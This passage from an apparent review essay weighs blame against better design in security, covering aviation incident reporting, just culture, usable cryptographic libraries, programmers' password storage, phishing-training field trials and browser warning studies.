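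Denmark has the most detailed before-and-after figures. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), written by a former director at the authority, says that half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. The drop followed a loss of privacy rather than a new penalty, which makes it unusually relevant to shame. However, pilots also had no protection from prosecution at the time and may have feared being prosecuted.

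The Danish parliament then changed the law. From August 2001, reports were confidential and the authorities could not use them to prosecute the person who filed them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the increase in flight safety reports at more than 75%.

Total reports from air traffic controllers rose far more sharply, from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after, according to GAIN. Reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The like-for-like increase was therefore about threefold, and most of the 980 reports concerned events that controllers had not been reporting at all.

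The title of the Danish paper indicates that reporting also became mandatory. Denmark removed the punishment for an honest mistake and introduced one for concealing it, so we can't attribute the increase to the first change alone. The air traffic service also briefed its controllers at length, let them report from any computer, set up a department with six investigators and told each reporter what the investigation had found. Controllers had immunity only if they reported within 72 hours, and the law did not protect them if there had been an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

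Evidence from two other countries helps to separate these effects. In 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found that they bore some blame but did not punish them. Moxon reports in Flight International that, according to Eurocontrol, controllers then sent in 50% fewer incident reports. Fear went up and reporting went down, and Moxon mentions no change in whether reporting was compulsory. Eurocontrol was campaigning for legal protection for controllers when it gave this figure, so it had a reason to choose a striking example.

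*Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a reporting programme in the United States under which air traffic controllers filed far more reports than before. Officials also found the reports more candid. The programme was voluntary, so compulsion can't explain the increase.

Dekker and Laursen go further, stating that every system that switched to confidential reporting had a huge increase in reports. One of the two sources they cite is Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic service and also supplied figures to GAIN, so their claim rests partly on the same Danish case.

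In medicine, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (*From blame to learning*, 2026) trained all 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in just culture and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. Afterwards, the staff nurses said they kept silent less and reported errors more often and more accurately. The improvements were very large, around one and a half standard deviations. But the study had no comparison group, and the nurses were rating their own behaviour just after hospital managers had made clear which answers they hoped for. Counts of actual incident reports would have been more convincing.

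*Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* lists fear as a reason nurses keep quiet, along with a lack of belief that reporting will lead to any improvement. Some employees in the shadow-security interviews had the same complaint about reporting. An employer that stopped blaming people but still ignored their reports might gain very little.

### The case for punishment and fear

Security researchers borrowed deterrence theory from criminology. It predicts that people break rules less often when they expect a penalty, which can be informal, such as colleagues' disapproval. The advice that Sasse and colleagues gave in 2001, to punish bad password behaviour where other staff could see it, fits this theory.

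*Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations* (2019) treats shame as useful. An employee who shares a network password tells himself that nobody will get hurt, and this excuse reduces the shame and guilt that might have stopped him. The paper therefore proposes removing such excuses by clarifying the rules, appealing to conscience and helping employees comply. A usable-security researcher would welcome the help with complying. But some excuses are true. The staff in the shadow-security study who borrowed a colleague's account were still waiting for their own, and appealing to their conscience would not have shortened the wait.

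Deterrence theory and the shame survey can both be right, because a threat affects everybody before a mistake, while shaming affects one person after it. Suppose that employees click on 100 phishing links a year and report 90, leaving 10 unreported. The company announces that it will punish people who click, and clicks fall to 80. If the reporting rate also halves, employees report 36 of the 80 and leave 44 unreported. Clicks would have to fall to about 18 to bring the number unreported back down to 10. These numbers are invented too, and they exaggerate the problem wherever software detects the intruder without a report. But they show why fewer mistakes are not enough to justify punishment when the organisation depends on people to report their mistakes.

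It also matters whether the person made a conscious choice. GAIN quotes the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which argues that people who know that carelessness may be punished have an additional motive to take care. It also quotes two legal scholars who disagree, Robinson and Grall, who wrote that someone unaware of a risk arguably cannot be deterred. An employee knows when he is sharing a password, but not when he is falling for a good phishing email. Someone whose agent is reachable from the internet because of a setting they have never heard of is also unaware of it.

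A message can also frighten people by describing the threat itself, without mentioning punishment. Psychologists call this a fear appeal. Dupuis and Renaud (2020), in *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals*, have ethical concerns about frightening people but acknowledge that many researchers who experimented with fear appeals in security report positive results. Renaud (2020), in *Why companies should stop scaring employees about cybersecurity*, writes that "Fear doesn't work". She accepts that a scare may get people to act in the moment, but objects that it does not keep them committed. Constant anxiety makes it harder to think clearly about threats, and employees may decide that their bosses are exaggerating. If she is right, a fear appeal might work for getting someone to install an update today but not for building a habit.

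Another argument for blame doesn't depend on its effects. If a careless builder exposes other people's data, those people are owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, even if holding the builder responsible makes nobody more careful. GAIN accepts a version of this argument, warning that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with employees and offend against natural justice. Renaud wants employers to hold people accountable by helping them to correct the mistake. *Contemplating Blame in Cyber Security*, which she wrote with two other colleagues, examines when blame might be appropriate.

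A company can hold an engineer accountable without humiliating them. It can make the engineer explain what went wrong and help fix it, and can compensate its customers, without circulating the engineer's name. The accountability argument is a good reply to people who want no blame at all, but it doesn't support mocking beginners.

### From reports to safer practice

The claim about blame concerns how quickly safe practice spreads, which the security research described here did not measure. Renaud, Searle and Dupuis recorded how people felt and whether they still got on with their employer. In the later study, 60 participants predicted how fictional people would behave. Neither study followed blamed and unblamed people for several years to see who started using a password manager or stopped sharing accounts.

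Hospital research comes a little closer to measuring outcomes. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* found that a blame culture persists in some health services, and it cites evidence that hospitals with a better safety culture have fewer adverse events. This is a correlation, and better staffing might explain both.

Danish aviation has one series that runs for years. Christensen counted runway incursions by private aircraft after the authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002:

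| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway incursions | 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The count more than doubled and then fell by over 80%. The first jump could easily be pilots reporting incursions they would once have ignored. The later fall seems more likely to be a real improvement than a loss of interest in reporting, because the authority received an average of 3,700 reports of all kinds per year up to early 2007, slightly more than the 3,617 it received in 2002. The reports had also shown that the problem lay mainly at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, which an investigator would struggle to learn by disciplining pilots one at a time. Still, Christensen has no similar airport without the campaign to compare it with, and the figures can't separate the effect of protecting pilots who reported from the effect of telling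 them where the danger was.

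## Laboratory experiments with users and programmers

Officials who read incident reports see only the mistakes that people notice and admit to. In a laboratory, researchers can watch the mistakes happen.

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) watched people use PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. They picked it because its interface was good by the usual standards and its maker advertised it to novices. They suspected those standards were too low for security software.

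PGP gives each person two keys. Anyone can use your public key to encrypt a message to you, but only your private key can decrypt it. To write to five people, you therefore need a public key from each of them.

The 12 participants were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five colleagues. They had 90 minutes and the manuals, and could email questions to the experimenter, who played the colleagues.

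| What participants did (some appear in several rows) | Number out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sent the whole team a correctly encrypted message | 4 |
| Sent the secret without encrypting it | 3 |
| Encrypted messages to the team with only their own public key | 7 |
| Created keys for their colleagues instead of fetching the real ones | 1 |
| Never worked out how to encrypt | 1 |
| Forgot their pass phrase during the test | 1 |

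Whitten and Tygar also reviewed the interface themselves and found a likely source of confusion. An ordinary key both locks and unlocks a door, and PGP's pictures of keys and padlocks did nothing to correct the idea that encryption keys work the same way. Someone who believes this could easily encrypt with their own key.

The participants spent an hour and a half on the task, so it is hard to call them careless. But they did lack knowledge, so the study doesn't refute the view that users' ignorance is to blame. Whitten and Tygar answer that view with their definition of usable security software, which judges a program by the people "who are expected to use it", so a program sold to novices fails if novices can't use it.

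A larger gap in the study is that every participant used the same program, PGP 5.0. Most of them failed with it, but the results don't show how much a better design would have helped. With only 12 participants, four of whom succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Two of those four had also needed fairly explicit hints. One participant who sent the secret unprotected seems to have assumed that PGP had encrypted it automatically, as many messaging apps now do.

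### The argument over developers

Agent builders are more like programmers than like the campaign volunteers, because their mistakes can expose their customers. Programmers rarely write their own encryption. They use a library of ready-made code through its API (application programming interface), the set of commands the library offers to other programs.

Wurster and van Oorschot (2008) argued in *The Developer is the Enemy* that security specialists were wrong to rely on application developers as allies. Specialists ask how an attacker could get around each new mechanism, and Wurster and van Oorschot wanted them to ask how a developer could get around it too. In their view, developers prefer adding features to testing them, are rarely judged on security, and choose the easiest library even if it is insecure.

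Although this sounds like the user-error framing, they proposed improving the tools. They thought it hopeless to turn every developer into a security expert. They pointed out that graphic artists who design web page templates can open a site to attack, yet nobody expects artists to study web security. They thought it would be more efficient to fix the relatively few libraries that everyone uses. Their main example was the buffer overflow, a common memory error. Few developers ran the tools for finding such errors, whereas changes to operating systems protected programs with little effort from developers. They gave no figures for either claim.

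In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), Green and Smith complained that designers of cryptographic libraries see programmers as experts who should know better, and argued that libraries should suit ordinary developers. *Usable Crypto APIs*, a guideline page from the German university H-BRS, lists their ten recommendations, including that a library should have safe defaults, require no knowledge of cryptography and produce a visible error when used incorrectly. Ideally, ordinary functions handle the encryption, so most developers never have to deal with it.

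Both papers make the remedy claim, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ more on how much control developers should keep. Wurster and van Oorschot proposed warnings that developers could remove only by fixing or documenting the problem. Green and Smith recommended a testing mode in which developers can reduce or remove security. A strict tool prevents temporary shortcuts from reaching customers but may drive developers to a less strict one. A testing mode is more convenient, but someone has to remember to turn it off.

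Das Chowdhury, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *Developers are Neither Enemies Nor Users*, rejected both descriptions and called developers collaborators. The hostility also appeared outside paper titles. In a 2019 blog post, *Developers Are Not Idiots*, a security consultant described researchers yelling at volunteers on the code-sharing site GitHub and conference jokes about developers, but thought that only a vocal minority behaved this way.

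*Don't forget your classics* (2021) traced recommendations for usable APIs through the research literature and found empirical support for fewer than a quarter of them. Recommendations about security APIs had even less support.

### A choice the programmer doesn't notice

Researchers examined more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography and found at least one of six common errors in nearly 90% of them. To find out why, Acar, Backes and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare several cryptographic libraries, which they published in 2017 as *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*.

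Two of the libraries that Acar and colleagues compared illustrate how a library can lead a programmer into an error. With PyCrypto, then the most popular general-purpose cryptographic library for the Python language, a programmer can encrypt a message like this:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES
cipher = AES.new(key)
secret = cipher.encrypt(message)
```

The simpler part of another library, cryptography.io, does the job like this:

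```python
from cryptography.fernet import Fernet
key = Fernet.generate_key()
secret = Fernet(key).encrypt(message)
```

AES is a sound cipher, but it works on blocks of 16 bytes, so someone has to decide how to handle longer messages. The first example doesn't specify this, so PyCrypto uses its default, a mode called ECB. ECB encrypts each block separately, and identical blocks look identical after encryption. Suppose an app stores reports that each begin with a 16-character code for a location. A thief can't read the codes but can see which reports share one. If he knows where one report was written, he also knows where every report with the same code was written.

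The programmer gets no warning of this. The program runs, the message decrypts correctly, and an ordinary test passes. A programmer who looks up the modes and picks a better one usually also has to supply an unpredictable starting value. PyCrypto's default is an empty value, which is insecure, and the test still passes with it. The second example requires none of these choices.

Programmers also make such mistakes in real products. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes how, in early 2012, PayPal's payment software had turned off two checks on the identity of the server it was connecting to. The developers noticed the danger and tried to fix it by setting both options to "TRUE". But one option expected a number. Zero turned the check off, one was a debugging setting that did not enforce it, and two turned it on. The programming language converted "TRUE" to one, so that check still didn't work.

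### Five libraries and 256 programmers

Acar and colleagues emailed about 52,000 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub. They analysed results from 256 of them, all unpaid volunteers. About three quarters of the volunteers programmed for a living, and a similar share had no background in security.

The researchers asked participants to imagine an app for people who collect evidence of pollution or human trafficking in dangerous places, where someone might seize their devices. They randomly assigned each participant one of five libraries and either an easier or a harder set of tasks. The easier set used symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Participants had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file and use it to encrypt text. The harder set used public and private keys, and included checking a certificate, a digital document used to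 verify a server's identity.

Two reviewers checked whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. They rated a solution insecure if it contained even one weak choice. The table gives the results for the easier tasks, with PyCrypto as the baseline.

| Library | Makes usability claims | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure | Users' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
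| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.20 (may be chance) | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.68 (may be chance) | 19.34 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 24.54 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.58 (may be chance) | 11.29 | 67.2 |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a fifth of the working PyCrypto solutions had been secure (an invented figure), the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 19.34 gives odds of nearly 5 to 1, or a success rate of about 83%.

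Of the 41 people who did the easier tasks with PyCrypto, 23 encrypted the text in a weak mode and 29 used a fixed starting value. None of the 88 people who used the three simplified libraries made either mistake. This strongly supports the design claim, because the researchers assigned each person a library and the simplified libraries removed the choices that allowed these mistakes.

Keyczar, however, shows that a simple interface isn't enough. Its users had to make very few decisions, but most of them could not get it to work. The 37 people who used it attempted 91 tasks and completed 23, and 18 of those solutions were secure. Only about one task in five, then, produced working, secure code.

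Acar and colleagues attribute this mainly to Keyczar's documentation, an 11-page technical report with a few shortened examples. It did not explain how to create a key from within a program. One participant left a comment in giant letters made of punctuation, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." A programmer who gives up on Keyczar might turn to PyCrypto, which participants liked better but used less securely.

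The figure of 24.54 probably makes Keyczar look more secure than it is, because the researchers assessed security only where the code worked, and the few people who got Keyczar working may have been unusually able. Dropout rates also differed. For the easier tasks, 136 people agreed to take part with each of PyCrypto and Keyczar, but 48 PyCrypto users reached the final survey and only 26 Keyczar users did. Acar and colleagues argue that relying on volunteers affects every library equally, but that argument doesn't cover people who left because their library was too hard.

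A comparison within cryptography.io avoids some of these problems. The library has a simple layer, "recipes", and a complicated one, "hazmat" (short for hazardous materials). Participants using the library could do most of the easier tasks with recipes but needed hazmat for much of the harder set. Their odds of writing secure code were 19 times those of PyCrypto users on the easier tasks, but about 1.5 times on the harder ones.

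Mistakes also reappeared where a library lacked a needed function or explanation. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, and 17 of the 29 people who used it for the easier tasks improvised an insecure one. Cryptography.io had such a function, but its documentation did not explain why the random value in its example had to be random, and ten participants used a fixed one. Certificate checking was the hardest task. Only 22.4% of the attempts worked, and none was secure.

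In 78 of 396 working solutions, about 20%, the participant wrote insecure code but believed it was secure. No library made this mistake significantly less common. Telling these programmers to be careful would have done little good, because they already thought they were being careful.

Python experience did not predict secure code either. A security background seemed to help somewhat, but the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, with 307 GitHub users, however, Acar and colleagues found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code, so the evidence doesn't rule out education as a remedy.

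### Code from the internet

Participants who pasted in code had about three times the odds of producing a working solution, but its security depended on the code they found. Acar and colleagues describe 11 PyCrypto users who chose DES, an obsolete cipher. Nine of them named sources that contained insecure code, either blog posts or answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. M2Crypto also left the choice of cipher to the programmer, and its documentation had no examples, but none of its users chose a weak cipher. The top search results for M2Crypto used AES, while those for PyCrypto used DES.

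An earlier experiment by Acar and colleagues, *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), examined sources of help directly. Developers completed four Android programming tasks, which involved storing data, making secure web connections, passing messages between parts of an app and setting permissions. Developers who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code, according to the summary of the result in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019).

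These developers often went to Stack Overflow because the official documentation had not helped them, as several M2Crypto users said. *Usability Smells* (Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid, 2019) examined 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven cryptographic libraries and identified 16 kinds of difficulty, including missing documentation and a lack of example code. The questions came from people working on their own projects, so they are a useful check on the laboratory results. But they leave out the mistakes of programmers who wrongly believe their code is secure, since those programmers have no reason to ask.

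A library can also warn programmers while they work. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested security advice built into an API in an experiment with 53 GitHub users. Of the participants who received a warning, 73% improved their insecure code.

### Asking for security

Acar and colleagues told participants that the app's users might be in danger. Naiakshina and colleagues studied what programmers do when nobody mentions security, on a task where the need for it should be fairly obvious.

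If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them all. The website should store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. It should also add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Functions such as bcrypt add the salt automatically and are deliberately slow, which slows down guessing.

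In two studies published in 2017 and 2018, researchers asked 40 computer science students to write the registration page for a university social network. They told half of the students to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the rest. Twelve of the 20 students who received the instruction achieved some level of security. None of the other 20 stored passwords securely, although two tried and gave up.

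The tools also mattered. Half the students used Spring, a programming framework with built-in support for storing passwords. Among the students who implemented any security, all but one of the Spring users scored six out of seven for quality, while those who had to write the scrambling step themselves scored between two and six. Every student with a secure solution had copied code, which suggests that good examples are more useful than a ban on copying.

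Fifteen of the 28 students whose solutions were insecure said they would have done better for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina and colleagues posed as a start-up with a photo-sharing site and hired developers through Freelancer.com. They offered €100 or €200 and again asked only half of the developers for secure storage. The table shows how many freelancers submitted a secure solution on their first attempt. It leaves out one of the 43, who had guessed that the job was a study.

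| Pay offered | Asked for secure storage | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| €200 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

Asking programmers to store passwords securely had an effect too large to attribute to chance. Higher pay may also have helped, but the groups were too small to tell. Many of the freelancers stored passwords as plain text even though they believed they were working for a real company, which weakens the students' excuse that they were not.

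The researchers asked the 18 freelancers who had submitted work without protecting the passwords to add security, and 12 did. One switched to bcrypt and earned six points within about four minutes of the request. He clearly knew how to protect passwords but had not thought it was part of the job. Other freelancers said that clients should state security requirements, and one asked for an extra €20 to meet them.

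Asking for security got more people to attempt it than to do it well. Naiakshina and colleagues counted any hashed password as secure, even if it was hashed with MD5, an outdated function that lets attackers test guesses very quickly. Nine of the 29 solutions that eventually counted as secure used MD5 without a salt. Only six of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security, and two of the 21 who were not, scored at least five out of seven on their first attempt. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

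Some freelancers also misunderstood what security required. Eight ended up encoding the passwords in Base64, which anyone can reverse without a key. One of them called the result "very tough to decrypt". Six used encryption, which lets anyone with the key recover every password, and nearly all of these freelancers built the key from the name of the company's website.

A few of these cases fit the user-error framing. One freelancer was told to store passwords securely, knew that Base64 was the wrong technique and submitted it anyway. Under just-culture principles, that looks more like recklessness than an honest mistake. In most of the other cases, the instructions and tools explain much of what went wrong. But clients have to know to ask for security, and a hobbyist is often both client and developer. The same problem arises when someone asks an AI coding tool for a feature without mentioning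 security.

### Real projects and incentives

Students and freelancers may not represent programmers with permanent jobs, who have colleagues and a reputation to protect. For this reason, the *Security Developer Study* from the University of Bonn's Behavioural Security Research Group extended the password comparison to company developers. But a short task still leaves out most of what happens to code in a company, including review before release and years of maintenance. Reviewers might catch a mistake that a participant misses in a 90-minute session, and a sound design might deteriorate as other people change it.

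Experimenters also make some decisions that developers normally have to make themselves. Acar and colleagues studied people who knew they had to encrypt something and had been given a library to do it. They acknowledged that a better library can't help a developer who never thinks of encryption or who decides to invent a method. A better library may therefore improve ordinary software less than their experiment suggests.

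No participant in these studies risked losing customers or being sued over a mistake. The researchers also did not vary the blame participants received, so the experiments do not test the blame claim.

These experiments come closest to measuring incentives in how many developers accepted the freelance job. When the description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 developers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. When it didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted €100 and 11 of 14 accepted €200. Some developers apparently saw security as extra work and wanted to be paid for it, so a client with a small budget might get more applicants by leaving security out of the description.

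## Field trials of training and warnings

Employers can test security education by sending employees simulated phishing emails at unannounced times and recording who clicks. In the usual form, called embedded training, anyone who falls for an email lands on a page that explains the trick.

### Two large trials of phishing lessons

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company chose 14,733 of them at random and sent each eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the participants saw a lesson if they did something dangerous beyond clicking, such as entering a password. The other half never saw one.

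The half with lessons took the dangerous step more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155 in the other half, or about 4.6% and 3.7% of the emails sent. A lesson can't affect a person's first failure, so repeated failures are the better test. In the half with lessons, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

Lain and colleagues used a questionnaire to look for the reason. Of the respondents who remembered the lesson page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have concluded that someone else was dealing with the problem. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. The company let people close the lesson without reading it, so the trial can't show what a compulsory lesson would have done.

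Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, compared four kinds of lesson. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees and randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. The control group saw an ordinary error page when they clicked. The other four groups got either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or about the exact email the person had fallen for.

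Employees in the lesson groups had an average click rate per email only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

The hospital also required a general security course every year. Employees took it on different dates, so Ho and colleagues could check whether people who had just finished it clicked less. They found no significant difference, even between employees who had finished within the past month and those who were overdue. This comparison would not detect a benefit that lasted for years, but earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

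### Why the lessons did so little

Most people who clicked barely looked at the lesson.

| Lesson | Sessions closed at once | Median time on page | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, static | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| General, interactive | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| About the email, static | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| About the email, interactive | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

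Employees completed 24% of the training sessions. They were no less likely to finish a repeat lesson than their first, so they had not just grown tired of the training. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to whatever they are doing on the computer, which fits what employees said in the interviews about password rules. Embedded training also misses most of the staff. A typical email fooled about 10% of recipients, so the other 90% received no training that month, although many of them clicked on a later email.

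People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered one and didn't finish it. Each additional static lesson completed, however, was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the interactive lessons taught something useful. They argue that if the people who finished were just more careful by nature, those who finished static lessons should have done better too. This argument isn't conclusive, because employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson but only had to press a button at the bottom of the page to complete a static one. Finishing an interactive lesson may therefore be a better sign of a conscientious person than finishing a static one.

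Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm where training was compulsory. One group watched videos and took a quiz, a second also did interactive exercises, and a control group had its training postponed. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked or how many reported the email.

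However, the control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed nearly everyone trained on schedule. If about 10% of them clicked, chance could shift that rate by almost three points either way. The trial could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in San Diego, but it would probably have detected a large one.

### The case for training

Supporters of training can cite many studies with better results. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* and found that training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated improvement in behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.80. Prümmer and colleagues call this a "clear inability" to change behaviour, which is too strong, because the range includes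 a large benefit as well as none.

Companies that sell training report much bigger effects. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) describes research by KnowBe4, which also supplied the annual course in San Diego. KnowBe4 analysed 42 million simulations worldwide and says that organisations in Africa can reduce susceptibility by 79% after a year of training. A fall over time doesn't show that training caused it, because click rates also depend on which email is sent. If the San Diego hospital had started with the vacation email and ended with the Outlook one, it would have recorded a 94% improvement even if no one had learned anything.

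Academic researchers have also found improvements over time. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth and Dubniczky, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year and found that the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. The comparison was with a starting baseline, so easier emails could explain part of the drop. According to a Tel Aviv University summary of experiments at an institution with about 5,000 employees, simulations reduced clicks, but the timing and content of the lessons made no significant difference. Ho and colleagues object that this work lacked a true control group.

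If the content hardly matters, simulations may work mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Lain and colleagues tested this in a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues, embedded training produced small improvements this time, but employees who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again did just as well. The threat may have deterred them, or any reminder might have had the same effect. Click rates also don't measure whether the threat discouraged reporting.

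Proofpoint, which supplied the embedded lessons used in San Diego, replied that the disappointing results were predictable from research on learning, and offered advice on designing better programmes. The response is reasonable, but in making it the company also conceded that the standard format is weak.

The best evidence for involving employees in detecting phishing comes from reporting buttons. Lain and colleagues worked with a company that added a reporting button to its email program. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. They estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees, the company would receive between eight and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes. It could then block the email for everyone else. In the last five months of the trial, employees' reports of real emails led the company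 to discover 252 large phishing campaigns.

Employees' reports created little extra work because software checked them first, leaving IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to examine. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email reported more. But of the people who fell for a simulation and saw no lesson, only 6% reported the email straight away, so an organisation can't count on victims to report an attack promptly.

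Training can also be judged by whether people report phishing emails. One click can be enough for an attacker, and no training has reduced clicks to zero, but one early report can protect hundreds of colleagues. A hobbyist who runs an agent alone has no colleagues to send that report. Rozema and Davis compared the order of events for each combination of email and training group, and in 36–55% of cases someone reported the email before anyone clicked. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and recommends that organisations measure reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

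### Do people heed browser warnings?

Browser warnings give advice when people need it, but laboratory studies had suggested that they were useless. In one study, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users ignored a warning on their own bank's website. However, over 40% of the participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

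In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome. The users had agreed to share such data. The table shows how often they continued to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
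| Faulty security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings, which is strong evidence against the view that users always ignore security advice. Users of two browsers also responded very differently to the same kind of problem, which supports the design claim.

Not all of the 37-point gap in certificate warnings is due to better design. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited a second site nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also completely blocked some important sites, which removed warnings that people would probably have obeyed.

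Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed warnings. In Firefox, 34.8% of Linux users continued past a phishing warning, compared with 8.9% of Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks. If so, a hobbyist who knows enough to install an agent on a server may not be especially receptive to warnings.

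Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. In her slides, Felt, of Chrome's security team, separated the goal of getting users to understand a warning from the goal of getting them to follow its advice. According to TLSeminar's *Usable Security in TLS*, the new design replaced technical jargon with simpler text. A bright blue button led back to safety, and the option to continue was a grey link that took an extra click to reach.

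Google's designers reported in 2015 that they had failed to produce a warning people understood well, but that nearly 30% more of all users turned back, which they credited to the visual cues. The redesign supports the remedy claim better than it supports education, because people became safer without learning much about the danger. The increase also means that more people turned back when nothing was wrong.

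### What false alarms teach

Akhawe, Amann and colleagues explain in *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?* that a browser can't distinguish an attack from a harmless mistake in a server's settings. Because attacks are rare, users get used to false alarms and pay less attention to warnings.

Suppose that an attacker intercepts one connection in a million, and that the browser always detects it. Suppose also that 1.54% of harmless connections trigger a warning. A million connections then produce one true warning and about 15,400 false ones, so

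chance that a warning is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 15,400) ≈ 0.0065%.

If one warning in 15,401 is real, someone who saw one warning a day would wait an average of 42 years for a real one. If turning back takes a minute each time, obeying all 15,401 warnings takes about 257 hours and prevents one attack. By the test Herley applied to security advice, obeying them makes sense only if the attack would take up more than 257 hours of the user's time.

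A sensible user learns to click through certificate warnings because each time, the page loads and nothing bad happens. Even in a real attack the page would probably load as usual, so the user might never discover the mistake. A course on certificates would not make a warning more likely to be real. If browser makers cut false alarms by 99%, to 154 for each true one, obeying every warning would take about two and a half hours per attack prevented, which could be worthwhile.

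The average hides some differences between warnings. An unexpected warning about a bank's site on hotel Wi-Fi deserves more attention than a familiar one about a hobby site. Chrome users seem to have made a similar distinction. They continued past 81.8% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

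People also heeded malware and phishing warnings much more often, and almost all of those warnings were correct. The calculation predicts this result, but the warnings differed in other ways too, so it doesn't prove that accuracy made the difference. Approval prompts in coding agents could likewise make users pay less attention if nearly every request is harmless.

*Where the Wild Warnings Are* examined over 300 million certificate errors in Chrome and found that harmless conditions cause hundreds of millions of false warnings a month. Felt's slides list some of the causes, including antivirus software, the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks and a wrong clock on the user's computer, which the user can correct. Website owners also make mistakes with certificates. Users can't fix these mistakes, but automatic certificates can prevent them.

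### Telling server owners about a flaw

Researchers who scan the internet for insecure servers can write to the owners, who can fix the problem. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about problems such as exposed industrial control systems, and left others uninformed for comparison. Emailing the network's listed contact directly, with full details in the message, worked best. Going through national emergency response teams worked less well. Even with the best method, most contacts took no action, many repairs were incomplete, and repeating the message did not help.

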